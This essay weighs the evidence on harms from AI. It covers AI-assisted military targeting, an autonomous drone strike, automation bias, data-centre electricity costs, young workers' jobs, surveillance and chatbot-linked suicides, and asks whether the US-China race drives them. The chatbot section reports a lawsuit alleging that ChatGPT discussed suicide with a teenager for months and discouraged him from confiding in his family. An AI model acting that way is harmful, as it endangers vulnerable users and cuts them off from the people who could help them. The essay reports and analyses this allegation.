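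Some commentators infer AI's involvement from the speed of the bombing. On the blog AI Realist, msukhareva notes that the United States and Israel carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, or about one every 48 seconds, and cites a military expert who thought this highly unlikely without AI. But many aircraft and missile crews were working at once, and the two countries could have drawn up their target lists long before the war. The pace of the strikes is therefore weak evidence of how long anyone spent on a target.

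Vision of Humanity describes an American goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, and treats Cooper's remarks as apparent confirmation that his forces had reached it, but Cooper gave no hourly rate. Even if they did reach it, 100 officers sharing the work would have had six minutes for each decision. The same article cites a count of more than 1,700 civilian deaths in the war, which includes deaths from strikes that didn't involve AI.

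### Two earlier American strikes

Two older cases show more about AI's part in particular deaths. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, describes one from a night in October 2019, when American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Nearby, two friends were driving a farm worker named Barakat home. Maven's image-recognition software detected their vehicle, which American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The helicopter attack killed the two friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected his claim that he was a victim of the raid and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

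AI's part is unusually clear in this case, because the commander probably would not have ordered the attack if the software had not found the vehicle. But the software correctly detected a vehicle. If the men were farm workers, as Barakat says, the mistake was a human decision to treat them as a threat. In that case, an army could count the detection as a success even though the attack killed two civilians.

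In the other case, the United States has accepted responsibility for the death but has not confirmed that AI played a part. In February 2024, an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior American official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting. In late 2024, the military admitted that the strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians, and it later sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, a copy of an article from The Independent. But when Airwars and The Independent asked about the case, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular airstrikes. If that is true, nobody, including the military, can calculate how often its AI-assisted strikes kill civilians.

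### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, during a Russian drone attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, a drone exploded near people running for shelter. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Moffett calls this the first reported use of an autonomous weapon against civilians, though he adds that they were not its target.

Ukrainian investigators and other experts examined the wreckage, so the evidence about the machine here doesn't depend on an army's account. The New York Times reported their findings, and Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* repeats them. The drone had no parts for remote piloting. Its operators programmed it to fly to the area, and the software on board reportedly selected the object to attack. According to Moffett, its makers had trained it to find fuel canisters, but it miscalculated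 its path and exploded close to the three victims.

Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who doubted that the drone was fully autonomous, told Jacobin that it seemed to do what some Ukrainian drones already do. An operator picks out a tank or a person, and the drone follows the target by itself when jamming cuts the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile targeting. He also mentioned an American anti-ship missile that picks the most valuable ship in a group, or the next most valuable if another missile has already destroyed the first.

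Sparrow and Moffett largely agree about what the drone did. They disagree about whether a person has already selected the target by choosing what kind of object to attack (fuel canisters) and where to look for it (a petrol station). Nothing in either account suggests that the software chose to attack people, so Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, goes too far when he cites the case as an example of drones "deciding which humans to kill".

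AI may have contributed to these deaths by leaving nobody able to call off the attack. A pilot watching through a camera might have seen three people running and turned the drone away, although pilots do not always do so. An ordinary missile that missed a petrol station could also have killed the same people. Moffett argues that treating every fuel canister as a target was itself probably a war crime, which would mean that the people who programmed the drone committed the crime before it took off.

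### How an error travels through a kill chain

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive account by Airwars and the AI Now Institute, shows how mistakes can build up when an army uses AI at every stage of an attack. It follows a fictional strike through six stages: collecting data, surveillance, identifying a person, selecting a target, striking it and assessing the result. The technology it describes is real, and the story is roughly as follows.

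An army is watching a town in a neighbouring country. Software that scans satellite images for unusual activity has flagged twelve sites in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The army tracks every phone that enters the area, and a translation program renders part of a text message from one of them as "launching soon". The analyst on duty doesn't speak the dialect and the translator is unavailable, so she has to trust the program. The phrase sets off an emergency procedure.

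Telephone records link the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. Another program has scored every resident from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy army. Christo has a seven, the lowest score that counts as membership. Because of the emergency, the analyst has three minutes to review the evidence. The evidence includes two Facebook posts that might endorse the enemy's actions, six calls to enemy soldiers in two weeks, and camera footage that places him near an enemy base three times. She skips the rest and confirms the score. A drone then films four people loading what the software identifies as large boxes, and she recommends a strike before the trucks can leave.

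A civilian who lives near a base and has a brother in the army could produce the same calls and footage. The translation does the most damage, because it makes Christo look dangerous and leaves the analyst too little time to check it. Later evidence seems to confirm it, but by then she is already looking for signs of an attack.

Even fairly good software can produce frequent errors when a decision depends on several steps. Suppose a strike is justified only if five separate steps are all correct, and each is correct nine times in ten. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, all five steps will be correct only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). In practice, later steps can catch earlier errors. Khlaaf described a case from Gaza, which the Associated Press had investigated, in which a language model confused an Arabic word for a payment with "payload". People ended up on a target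 list as a result, but someone noticed the mistake.

The other calculation concerns scores like Christo's. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 adults, 200 are fighters. A program that correctly flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilians will list 180 fighters and 490 civilians, so almost three-quarters of the people on its list will be civilians. Any one civilian is unlikely to be flagged, but civilians outnumber fighters by so much that most of the people flagged are civilians.

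These numbers and the story are made up, so they are not evidence of how often real armies make such mistakes. Khlaaf put the systems' basic accuracy at 30 to 60 per cent, which she said was not very different from indiscriminate targeting, but she did not say which systems or tests she meant. Accuracy at recognising vehicles in drone video is also quite different from accuracy at identifying militants.

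### Why a person's approval may not help

Armies' main answer to such errors is that a person has to approve each strike. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds because of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output more than they should. Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross told Gault that the tendency is well known from civilian life and gets worse when people are tired, stressed or in a hurry, as soldiers in a war usually are.

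The value of human approval depends on how many mistakes the reviewer catches. If software proposes 100 targets and 10 are wrong, a reviewer who catches eight errors lets two through, while one who catches only one lets nine through. Even in the second case, the army can truthfully say that a human made every decision. The Lavender officer who told The Guardian that he had "zero added-value as a human" seems to have seen himself as the second kind of reviewer. His is a single account, and Gisel was giving an expert opinion, not measuring how targeting staff behave. But the officer's 20 seconds per target would have given even a sceptical reviewer little chance to find an error.

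Automation bias also weakens the distinction between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons. Khlaaf calls the distinction superficial in practice when the human reviewer is only a rubber stamp. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, similarly argues that the US Department of Defense should judge AI by how far people control the whole process rather than by whether there is a human "in the loop". By that standard, an army would also have to account for how much time its reviewers get, what evidence they see, and whether they ever reject a recommendation.

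AI can make the problem worse by reducing the number of reviewers. According to CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*, researchers at Georgetown University found in 2024 that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used AI to cut an intelligence-processing team from 2,000 people to 20. If the 20 handle as much material as the 2,000 did, each is responsible for 100 times as much. That may be a sensible use of people's time if the software is good, but it leaves fewer people to notice the software's mistakes.

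### The case for precision

Supporters of military AI can reply that war without it also does harm. David Deptula, a retired American air force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine for *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that people also die when strikes are delayed. In the early months of the war in Afghanistan, he said, a four-star general had to approve every bomb, and the United States once passed up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. Deptula asked how many people had died as a result. The magazine suggests that AI could make target vetting much faster and more accurate, which would give commanders more assurance that they were keeping civilian deaths low.

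Even Minab might support this view. If the inquiry is right, the strike happened because people left an old entry in a database. Software that compared every target with recent satellite images and public records of schools could have caught the error, and could have checked thousands of targets that human staff would not have had time to check. On this view, AI was not the problem in Minab, and the military may have used too little of it, or the wrong kind.

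AI can also protect an army's own soldiers. A drone that steers itself needs no crew close to the front. Help Net Security's article calls for strict limits, but predicts that responsible governments will use autonomous weapons to protect their personnel, defend their airspace and hit military targets more precisely. A former deputy defence minister said that AI in Ukraine went through more than 50,000 front-line videos a month to identify targets and map them. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in an explanation of the kill chain, cites this kind of data processing as a reason for investing heavily in AI. Ukraine is fighting an invasion, so meeting a demand to give up such tools would lead to more Ukrainian deaths.

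Supporters also deny that machines are taking over decisions from people. Cooper said that "humans will always make final decisions" about what to shoot and when. Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction was between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling it. Semafor found no sign that the military or Palantir wanted to remove people altogether. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that commanders and analysts must remain accountable for errors even when no person explicitly decided to strike a target.

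These arguments are reasonable, but most of them describe what AI could do. They also use "precision" to mean both hitting the chosen target and choosing the right one. The missiles in Minab seem to have hit what their operators aimed at, but to spare the girls in the school, the operators had to aim at something else. AI that improves guidance doesn't help with choosing targets, and AI that improves that choice would help only if commanders used it to reject targets as well as to find more.

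### The missing comparison

To prove that AI's precision saves civilian lives, an army would have to show that it kills fewer civilians with AI than it would without it, while critics who blame AI for civilian deaths would have to show that the army kills more with it.

The closest thing to a comparison is Shabibi's analysis of American operations in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017 at an airbase that US special forces were using. He found that civilian harm increased after that, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The analysis cannot show that AI caused the increase, although The Intercept published it under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, which suggests that it did. The number of American strikes that used Maven is classified, so Shabibi had to compare the periods before and after its arrival, and a change in the number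 of strikes or in the rules for approving them could have produced the same increase. His finding still counts against the claim that AI has already made American strikes safer, because there should have been some evidence of such an improvement.

A proper comparison would also have to separate civilian deaths per strike from total civilian deaths. Suppose an army without AI carries out 100 strikes and kills two civilians in each, for a total of 200. With AI, it kills only one civilian per strike but carries out 300 strikes, for a total of 300. AI has then halved the deaths per strike but led to 100 more deaths overall, so the army and its critics can each cite a true figure. The army might reply that the extra strikes shortened the war, but it would need separate evidence for that.

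Nobody has published figures for Lavender, Gospel or Maven that show the share of proposed targets that were wrong, the share that were still wrong after human review, and the results of teams doing the same work in the same war without AI. An army could learn some of this without risking anyone's life by giving two groups of analysts old cases with known outcomes and letting only one group use the software.

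The evidence is therefore strongest on how people used AI, as in the officers' accounts of 20-second checks in Gaza, and weakest on how many deaths the AI itself added. It supports demands for slower approval, better records and independent investigation. Those who signed the June 2026 statement against AI in the kill chain want much more, and they cannot yet prove that ending AI targeting would save lives overall. But they don't have access to the records that could settle the question, which the armies claiming greater precision would hold if they kept them.

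## What harm does the commercial race do now?

There is more public evidence about commercial AI than about military AI, including electricity prices, payrolls and court filings. People blame commercial AI mainly for the cost and pollution of data centres, lost jobs, surveillance, and injuries to chatbot users. The figures are good for electricity and employment but poor for surveillance and chatbots, and even where they are good, it may be unclear whether AI is the cause.

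### Data centres

AI companies train and run their models in data centres, buildings full of computers that need a lot of electricity and cooling. Data centres used 5 per cent of US electricity in 2024 and may use 9 to 17 per cent by 2030, according to *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026), a study from EPRI, the power industry's research institute. Data centres also store files and stream video, so only part of this electricity is for AI.

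The best evidence of a cost to households comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the electricity grid for 13 US states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. When it expects more demand, it has to buy more capacity, which pushes up the price for every customer. According to the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, data centres added $29.4 billion to the cost of the last four auctions, or 46 per cent of the total.

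Without that effect, wholesale power in the first half of 2026 would have cost $103.40 per megawatt-hour instead of $114.50. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 more a month if its supplier passed on the whole difference. Most of the recent price increase has other causes, since the price rose by about $38 from $76.16 a year earlier and the charges for data centres account for at most $11 of that. The full effect of data centres may be larger, because the estimate leaves out whatever they add to the price of the electricity itself and to transmission (Utility Dive, 2026).

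Much of this money pays for data centres that do not exist yet. Utility Dive reported that in the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres was for unbuilt ones that might open by mid-2027. So even this well-measured harm depends on a forecast of how much electricity AI companies and others will want, and customers will have to pay even if the forecast is wrong.

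Watten and colleagues found that data centres had the opposite effect in the country as a whole. Much of an electricity bill pays for fixed costs such as power lines. If a utility has $100 million of fixed costs and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, it must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. If a data centre then buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours, that charge falls to 8 cents. New demand can therefore lower everyone's price, as long as the utility can meet it cheaply.

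A simple comparison of states would not prove that data centres lower electricity prices, because companies may build where power is already cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore used a 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Fibre-optic cables mostly follow those highways, so states with more planned highway attracted more data centres, for reasons that should have little to do with electricity prices today. They estimated that doubling a state's data-centre capacity lowers household prices by 3.5 per cent, and that growth between 2019 and 2024 lowered them by roughly 6 per cent for the average customer. (Capacity rose by about 160 per cent, or 1.4 doublings, so compounding the 3.5 per cent estimate gives nearer 5 per cent.) The method would fail if highways affected electricity prices in another way, such as by attracting factories, though the study controls for population and economic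 activity.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that real electricity prices fell between 2019 and 2024 in the states where electricity demand grew fastest, according to the American Public Power Association. But Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026) says past trends may be a poor guide to future prices, and gives PJM as an example. Energy consultancy E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) cites a working paper that found a small average increase in electricity prices in a subset of US counties after their first data centre arrived.

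These findings can be reconciled, because the EPRI study ends in 2024, before PJM's expensive auctions affected bills. The study also warns that demand from much larger AI data centres could exceed the supply of new turbines and transformers. Opponents of data centres therefore have a strong complaint about PJM, but their case is weak for the United States as a whole, where average electricity prices after inflation are only 3 per cent higher than in 2019, according to Utility Dive.

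Harms from water use and pollution are more local. Lawrence Berkeley researchers estimated in 2024 that American data centres had directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water the year before. That is less than the country's public water systems supply in a day, but a cluster of data centres in a dry county could strain the local supply. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines to power a data centre before it had an air permit for them. Environmental lawyers counted as many as 35 turbines, and in July 2025 the county allowed 15. Identifying a turbine's owner is much easier than showing that its fumes gave a particular neighbour asthma, especially in a part of the city that already had plenty of industrial pollution.

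### Work

The best-known evidence on jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study of records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It sorts occupations by AI exposure, roughly how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations was 19 per cent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed ones. The gap had been 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

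Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations more exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the others. For every 100 young workers at the start, the more exposed occupations now have 89 and the others have 110, and 89 is 19 per cent less than 110. Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the figure does not mean that AI destroyed 19 per cent of young people's jobs in the more exposed ones.

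Some details do point to AI. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and held steady or grew where they mostly use it as an aid. Employers hired fewer beginners but did not dismiss more of them. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the results descriptive rather than causal. The gap shrinks when they account for education, it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and some trends began before ChatGPT. They found no economy-wide loss of jobs. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

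Another possible cause is remote work. Beginners learn by sitting near people who know the job, so they are harder to train and less attractive to hire when everyone works from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, point out that AI and remote work affect largely the same occupations. Software developers rank near the top for exposure to both, and electricians near the bottom. In a study that looks only at AI, the apparent effect of AI may therefore include the effect of remote work.

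Lambert and Schindler tested this with 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they analysed AI and remote work separately, high exposure to each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they put both in the same model, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often could not be distinguished from zero. They do not claim to rule out a large effect of AI on work, since their study covers only the relative hiring of junior and senior staff up to 2025.

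Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied with an analysis using Lambert and Schindler's data on remote work, and say the gap persists. Both groups could be right, because they measure different things. Brynjolfsson's Stanford study measures how many young people have jobs in one country up to mid-2026, while Lambert and Schindler measure who gets hired in four countries up to 2025. If AI's effect is recent and still growing, the Stanford data would show more of it.

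Several other findings count against AI as the main cause. Lambert and Schindler cite an estimate that remote work explains 64 per cent of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates since 2019. That rise began before generative AI was widely used. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) notes that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. The economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work but no consistent effect of AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026). NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms in which the heaviest spenders on AI increased their entry-level staff by 12 per cent in the two years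 after adopting it. This last result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because fast-growing companies can afford both more software and more staff.

According to Financial Express' *A brutal 11% plunge*, entry-level employees make up 19 per cent of the workforce at start-ups built around AI and 30 per cent at other start-ups, but the gap falls to about four percentage points after adjusting for industry and age. IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First* (2026) reports that the Bank of Korea counted 285,000 fewer workers aged 15 to 29 in June 2026 than four years earlier, with 94 per cent of the loss in industries highly exposed to AI. South Korea's young population is also shrinking, but that does not explain why the losses were so concentrated in those industries.

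*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports that unemployment among American graduates from occupations exposed to AI rose by 0.55 percentage points, but that more graduates aged 30 to 49 were working in those occupations, and that the decline was among young workers without degrees. The effect of AI on freelancers may be clearer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of an online marketplace where writers' monthly earnings had fallen by 5.2 per cent four months after ChatGPT's release. Little else would have changed in that time, but online freelancing is a small part of the labour market.

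### Surveillance

In the AI Now Institute report *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) name immigration enforcement as the clearest case of AI violating people's rights. They also object to software that monitors employees. A Common Dreams columnist complains that AI-linked devices already recognise faces and record licence plates, and that governments can buy the data. These harms are hard to measure because people seldom find out that software has flagged them and because, as Brennan and colleagues acknowledge, abuses were common in immigration enforcement before AI.

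Wrongful arrests are easier to trace to software. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for stealing watches, after face-recognition software matched his old driving-licence photograph to an image from a shop's security camera. He had not been there. The police had no other reason to suspect him, so the software clearly contributed to his arrest, as did the carelessness of the officers who trusted it. But the race to build frontier models had barely begun in 2020, and it contributed little to this kind of face recognition.

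Police can reply that face recognition has improved and catches criminals. London's Metropolitan Police reported more than 900 arrests from live face recognition in the year to September 2025, with 10 false alerts from over three million faces. These are the force's own figures, and most of the people wrongly flagged were black, but the results are far better than critics of the early systems would have expected.

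Improving accuracy does not remove the objection to surveillance, though. If a government uses cameras to identify everyone at a protest, more accurate software makes the harm worse. Some people who wanted to go will stay at home as a result, and their decision will go unrecorded.

### Chatbots

The most serious complaints about chatbots concern suicide. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead, including some based on product liability, the law that holds companies responsible for defective products. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several similar ones, so no court will decide whether the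 chatbot caused Sewell's death.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his death. They say ChatGPT discussed suicide with him for months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied causing his death and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The company had already acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

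These cases have better evidence than most claims about technology and mental health, because lawyers can use chat logs to show a court exactly what the chatbot wrote and when. The logs cannot establish what the teenager would have done without the chatbot, though, and many suicidal people have several reasons for despair.

No one knows how common such harm is, either. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. These people depend on the safeguards, but the estimate doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT has harmed, and some may have felt better afterwards. To measure the net effect, researchers would have to follow similar people who did and did not use a chatbot.

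### How the harms compare

The harm that researchers have measured best is not always the one most clearly due to AI.

| Harm | How well measured | How clearly AI is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity costs in PJM | 1st: the market monitor has auction data in dollars | 1st: data centres clearly raised the price, though some of their work is not AI |
| Fewer jobs for young workers | 2nd: payrolls cover millions of people | 4th: remote work and education may explain much of the gap |
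| Injuries to chatbot users | 3rd: there are lawsuits and company estimates, but no rate of injury | 3rd: logs show what the chatbot wrote, but not what would have happened without it |
| Surveillance | 4th: victims often never find out | 2nd: in known wrongful arrests, a false match led the police to the person |

A case against deploying AI also has to count AI's benefits, and the evidence for some of them is better than the evidence for the harms. In *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026), about 40 per cent of the control group found a job that lasted at least six months, and AI-based matching raised that share by 5.6 percentage points. The trial did not show that refugees found their first job sooner. Because it assigned people at random, it avoids the dispute about remote work that affects the Stanford study.

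The trial doesn't support the commercial race, however, because matching refugees doesn't require companies to compete over frontier models. Newport makes a similar point about AI that studies proteins or drives cars. He says it has very little to do with language models, and that slowing down OpenAI and Anthropic would leave most of that work untouched. The race's benefits come from products such as ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use each week, presumably because they find it useful. But most of them are not the people the race harms. A PJM customer who never uses a chatbot still pays for the data centres, and a graduate who can't find a first job gains little when AI makes experienced staff more productive.

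### Would ordinary regulation be enough?

Regulators could fix much of the problem with electricity bills without restricting AI. Monitoring Analytics wants data centres to buy their capacity in a separate auction, so that they pay for it themselves. That would make AI more expensive and might slow construction a little, but companies willing to pay could keep building. Air permits can deal with gas turbines in a similar way. Memphis had a permit system but let the turbines run before a permit was issued.

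Inadequate chatbot safeguards are also a familiar kind of problem. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires companion chatbots to have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people sue if a violation injures them. If courts treat chatbots as products, companies will have a financial reason to test them properly before release. Companies could meet these rules and still keep training larger models.

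Rules can also limit surveillance. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, the Detroit police agreed not to arrest anyone on the basis of a face-recognition match alone. Privacy law can restrict what companies collect and sell. It works less well against surveillance by the government that has to enforce it, but slowing the development of new models would not help there either, because the cameras and software already work.

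Harm to employment is the hardest of the four to regulate. Labour law can make a company give notice before it dismisses people, but it does little for someone the company never hired. Governments could pay for apprenticeships or training, which would help beginners whatever is making it harder for them to find work. If remote work is mainly to blame, employers can redesign it around mentoring, as the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* (2026) suggests. If AI is to blame, and if better models replace more beginners, slowing development might protect jobs that labour law cannot. However, the evidence against AI is weaker for employment than for the other three harms.

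These harms mostly support the case for regulation more directly than the case against the race. Newport agrees that they are avoidable. He compares OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face break-in to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway and hoping that one would go long enough without crashing to win a contest. He wants someone to intervene because he doubts that the companies will reform themselves, not because he wants AI research to stop.

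Brennan and colleagues would object to taking the harms one at a time. They think it matters more whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society than whether ChatGPT is useful, and that companies with so much money and control over infrastructure will keep finding ways around narrow rules. This is a better reason to oppose the companies than any single harm in the table. But they praise antitrust law as the remedy, citing the US government's attempt to make Google sell its Chrome browser. A court refused to order the sale in September 2025. Breaking up the largest companies would reduce their power, but it could also leave more of them competing to release the next model.

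## Does racing cause these harms, or would they happen anyway?

Harm from AI counts against racing only if racing causes it or makes it worse. Competition could contribute by leaving people too little time for testing, giving politicians a reason to reject regulation, or letting customers replace any supplier that sets limits. There is some evidence for each. But the race between the United States and China had little to do with some of the worst harms, and companies might have caused others just by pursuing profit.

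### Less time for testing

Pete Hegseth's January 2026 Department of War memorandum is the clearest evidence that racing leads officials to accept more risk. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment" because military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future. He also listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials had to eliminate.

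Inkstick, a magazine about security and foreign policy, complained that Hegseth measures success by how fast the military adopts AI rather than by how reliable the AI is. The complaint is mostly fair. He asked for figures on how quickly officials deploy AI and how much staff use it, and he ordered a budget review for any exercise that makes no meaningful use of it. But he also asked for measures of "mission impact", which could include reliability if officials define it that way.

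Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days, which leaves little time for checks. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) reports that the armed services usually take three to six months or longer to authorise new software for their networks. Some of the delay is waste. If the Navy wants to adapt a program that the Air Force has certified for predicting when aircraft engines will need repair, so that it works on ships' turbines, the Navy's testers start again and don't have to look at the Air Force's results. Ending that duplication would save time without making anyone less safe. Other delays protect people. For example, a Pentagon manual requires government testers to use data the contractor did not train on, because a program can do well on examples it has already seen and badly on new ones.

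Hegseth cannot abolish testing by himself. His monthly board can waive only requirements that are not set by statute, and a December 2025 defence act ordered the Pentagon to set up a team to write performance standards and testing procedures for AI models. But the rule about independent data comes from a manual, not a statute, so the board may be able to waive it.

To prove that the memorandum caused deaths, someone would have to show that officials skipped a test because of it and that the test would have prevented a death. No such case is public. The strike on the school in Minab came only seven weeks after the memorandum, the military had used Maven for years by then, and the inquiry blamed an old database entry. The deaths in Gaza and in the earlier American strikes in Syria and Iraq happened before Hegseth wrote it. The memorandum is a reason to expect more harm, but it explains little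 of the harm so far.

### How safe is safe enough?

The pressure to lower standards began before Hegseth. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and their allies have used talk of an arms race and speculation about extinction to discard safety thresholds that date from the Cold War. These thresholds set the level of risk above which somebody has to act and below which a society may accept the danger.

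Their main example comes from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. He proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to one a year for every 10,000 people, or 100 per million. Engineers can estimate how often each part of a reactor might fail and how many people would die as a result. If the total is above the limit, they have to change the design or keep the reactor shut. Starr also proposed a much lower design target. The passage Khlaaf and Myers West quote gives this target as both 10⁻⁸ and 0.1 deaths per million, which is 10⁻⁷, but even the higher figure is a thousandth of the limit.

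Engineers set similar thresholds for individual safety devices, such as an emergency shutdown system in a chemical plant. At the lowest of four standard levels, a device may fail 1 to 10 per cent of the times it is needed. At the highest, it may fail at most once in 10,000. Lavender's error rate, usually reported as about 10 per cent, would only just reach the lowest level. The comparison is loose, because wrongly listing a person as a militant is a different kind of failure from a valve that doesn't close. But engineers would not accept a 10 per cent failure rate in most equipment that protects lives.

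A threshold also has to apply to a particular use. Aviation regulators certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, and they have no test for vehicles in general. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that militaries should treat AI the same way, since a language model's score on a set of puzzles is little evidence of how well it can identify a target. They criticise Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that studied uses of generative AI, for testing general capabilities instead. A unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" later replaced the group.

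They also object to replacing safety with alignment. An AI system can do exactly what its makers want and still be dangerous. For instance, a targeting program might follow a database that lists a school as part of a military base. Hegseth left out this kind of danger when he weighed speed against imperfect alignment.

Khlaaf and Myers West show that people use the race to justify weaker standards, but not how many accidents this has caused. Starr's work is some evidence that racing doesn't make weaker standards inevitable, because he developed his thresholds while the United States was racing the Soviet Union to build more nuclear weapons. During that arms race, the United States had strict rules for power stations but was reckless in its weapons programme, exposing people in Nevada and Utah to fallout from bomb tests. Congress later paid compensation for this exposure.

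The best evidence that commercial racing cut safety testing short is an allegation in a lawsuit. Adam Raine's parents say OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model their son used, early to beat a Google launch in May 2024, and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI has said it did not cut corners. If the allegation is true, competition changed the company's decision and may have contributed to his death. But press reports at the time described these tests as checks for catastrophic dangers, so more of them might not have revealed how the chatbot would behave over months of conversation with a suicidal teenager. Google is also an American company, so a treaty with China would not have removed the pressure.

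Companies can also decide to slow down. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. According to Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*, a Ukrainian news article that draws on Reuters, no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei called it a significant concession, because the leading American companies are only months apart and their lead over Chinese ones is usually no more than six to twelve months. Anthropic faces as much competition as any other company, so companies in the race can evidently still choose to be cautious, though doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

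### An argument against regulation

American technology companies were using China as an argument against regulation well before ChatGPT. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the fear of losing to China back to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official decided it was a sales pitch. In 2018, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting face recognition would leave American companies behind their Chinese competitors.

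In *AI Arms Race 2.0*, a chapter of its report *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute found the same argument in campaigns against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust bills in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. The "2.0" refers to a later change, when companies that had cited China mainly to avoid rules began citing it to ask for public investment and subsidies as well. OpenAI has claimed that a right to train its models on copyrighted work is a matter of national security. In its proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, according to Transformer, and cited the country in every policy request.

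The states have been the main target, because Congress has passed so little AI regulation. In 2024 California's legislature approved SB 1047, a bill to make companies safety-test their most powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. The American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive said that a "patchwork" of state laws would help China surge ahead. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund called Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million to back candidates who favour AI and to oppose policies that might help China win.

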